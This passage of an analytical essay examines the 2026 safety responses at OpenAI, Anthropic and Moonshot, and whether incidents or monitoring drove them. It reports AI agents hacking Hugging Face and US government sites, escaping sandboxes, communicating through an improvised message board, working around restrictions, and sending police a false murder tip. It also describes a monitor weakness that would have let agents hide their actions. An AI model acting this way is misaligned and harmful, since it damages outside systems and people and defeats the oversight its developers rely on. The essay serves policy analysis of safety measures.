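The order of events suggests that the Hugging Face attack first prompted the pause. Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked when the two-week pause began, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates the start to late July. OpenAI did not decide until 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and it later wrote that it had paused training "after the recent Hugging Face incident". Its executives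 told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but a company may prefer to describe a forced change as part of a plan.

The framework better explains how OpenAI treated Astra. From 7 August the company monitored Astra whenever it used tools, and paused any work with it that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. This is some of the best evidence that a published framework has affected a frontier model's development. But OpenAI had discovered the attack less than three weeks earlier, and nobody knows whether it would have applied the framework as strictly if the attack had not happened.

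The most lasting change may be the extra compute used for monitoring. OpenAI now uses AI to monitor all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. One attack thus moved compute to safety within weeks, which OpenAI's 2023 promise to its Superalignment team had largely failed to do. However, monitoring current models is different from the research that team had planned.

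### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff and security tools noticed parts of the problem long before anyone paused training.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the problem did not learn how significant this was |
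| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders investigated a service that agents had overloaded | They repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping tests and connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day |
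| 20 September | A monitor flagged a model that had reached an outside chatbot | The run stopped about two and a half hours later, and training paused for 11 days |

The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the alert that OpenAI investigated but did not act on. By then OpenAI had paid for tools that could detect the danger, but the people using them either did not understand what they had found or did not think it serious enough to stop the test.

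OpenAI had also already built a better tool, monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them mainly on training and on models that its staff used, and did not run them on these hacking tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with knowledge of the attack.

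The testing contributed to the problem because OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards for it. The company later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. Assurance work can therefore cause the harm it is meant to prevent if the tests themselves are unsafe.

The new monitoring was tested in September, when a model that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI had taken about a week to discover the July attack. But an automatic shutdown then failed, which caused confusion and let the September run continue for hours. Kahn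 concluded that the August improvements had been insufficient.

The second pause must have begun around 20 September, the day of the escape and before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had misbehaved on US government websites. Training resumed on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the length of the pause at 11 days. News reports could give the impression that embarrassment caused the pause, because OpenAI announced it on 25 September, hours after the disclosure.

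OpenAI used those days to let teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents got out in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found before restarting training. The model in training now reads stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet.

### What outside evaluators added

Outside evaluators did not detect the July attack and had little opportunity to. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, first arrived at OpenAI on 29 July. They worked there for six days in total and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate, and its plans for preventing another attack were outside their remit. Their work explained the agents' behaviour and helped OpenAI write its own report, but they did not choose or approve the new safeguards.

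Later work had a more direct effect. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

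Another evaluator, Transluce, working from outside OpenAI, reported that agents apparently from the company had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. Outside evaluators can reveal incidents that a company has missed or not disclosed, but they see only the traces that agents leave on other people's systems.

### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

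Anthropic announced on 9 October that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the harm minimal.

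Incidents during hacking tests probably led to the general suspension. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during these tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The suspension did not come until a month after the last disclosure.

Other events that month may have contributed to the suspension. OpenAI paused training for the second time, and Anthropic signed the White House accord, which asks companies to stop their models from hacking into systems. The evidence that the accord led to the suspension is weak, because Anthropic had already found the problem in its own tests. Anthropic's safety policy probably did not require the suspension, because it sets no threshold for cyberattacks.

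The publicly funded UK AI Security Institute had also documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its own hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The institute restricted internet access in its tests before Anthropic did. Anthropic may have followed the institute's example, but it had enough incidents of its own to reach the same conclusion.

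In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Suspending internet access makes such actions much harder even when nobody is monitoring the model. It also makes tests less realistic, so Anthropic may learn less about how its models behave on real websites.

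### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed material about hacking from the text and practice tasks it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping the model's general coding skills. It did so without a known government order or a known attack by its own models. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November and said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

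Moonshot measured the effect of these precautions by comparing the model with a similar version trained without them. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the version without the precautions scored 90.5% and the one with them scored 81.0%. This comparison is close to ideal for measuring additionality, and few other safety measures have one like it.

The precautions had a modest effect. They doubled the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%, which lowered its score from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot's previous model had scored only 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), so the precautions reduced the gain from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth. The new model is still far better at hacking than the old one, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to teach it what Moonshot left out.

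The comparison shows how the removal affected the model, but not why Moonshot chose it. A week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities. Companies have to filter training material before they train on it, so the proposal came too late to cause the removal unless Moonshot knew about it in advance. The American incidents of the summer are a more plausible influence, and fear of AI hacking was widespread by then. Moonshot may also have wanted to look responsible to foreign customers and governments. A dated internal record of the decision would help distinguish these motives.

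Moonshot's case is evidence that companies sometimes adopt safety measures without being forced to. Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking ability but kept the coding skills that most customers pay for, so companies may be more willing to adopt measures that are unlikely to hurt sales.

### Whether incidents and state power were enough

Incidents and governments, rather than safety-focused framing or funding, probably caused most of these decisions. OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 but first paused training in 2026, soon after its agents attacked another company. Anthropic and the British institute also restricted their tests that year, which is consistent with incidents changing behaviour across the field. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face attack had started a broader shift in how AI laboratories thought about developing models safely. In June,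 a government did more to restrict releases than years of voluntary commitments had, even though it preferred to talk about winning.

The language of safety often came afterwards. OpenAI described its pause as "pacing model development", and Forlini noted that safety experts had used the same word in a public letter after the attack. The letter may have influenced how long OpenAI paused or how it explained the pause, but the attack had already given the company a reason to stop.

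Supporters of assurance can reply that an incident leads to action only if somebody notices it, understands it and can respond. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI found out only after its security monitoring raised the alert of 19 July. Without that monitoring and the records investigators examined, OpenAI might have gone on testing the same models for weeks. The September escape also supports this reply, because better monitoring revealed a much smaller incident before it could grow.

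However, the reply is too strong if it means that nobody acts without such capacity, because the government restricted GPT-5.6 without publishing any test result to justify it. Assurance seems to have affected how well officials responded more than whether they responded. Without an agreed test for Fable 5, officials withdrew the whole model, and once they could test a repair, they had a reason to let it return. The early warnings at OpenAI also show that being able to detect a problem achieves little when nobody has clear instructions to stop.

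If the July pause required both the attack and the monitoring, dividing the credit between them makes no sense. OpenAI would have had nothing to discover without the attack, and might have missed the attack without the monitoring. Each would then have an additionality of two weeks, because removing either would have prevented the whole two-week pause. A funder could truthfully say that monitoring made the pause possible, but not that more monitoring would have produced a pause in a year without an attack.

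In all five cases, somebody also acted, so they cannot show how often incidents lead to no action. Meta would be a useful comparison because it too reported that a model had escaped its test environment. If companies with weaker monitoring changed less after similar incidents, that would support the case for funding assurance. If they changed just as much, the incidents themselves would explain most of the changes.
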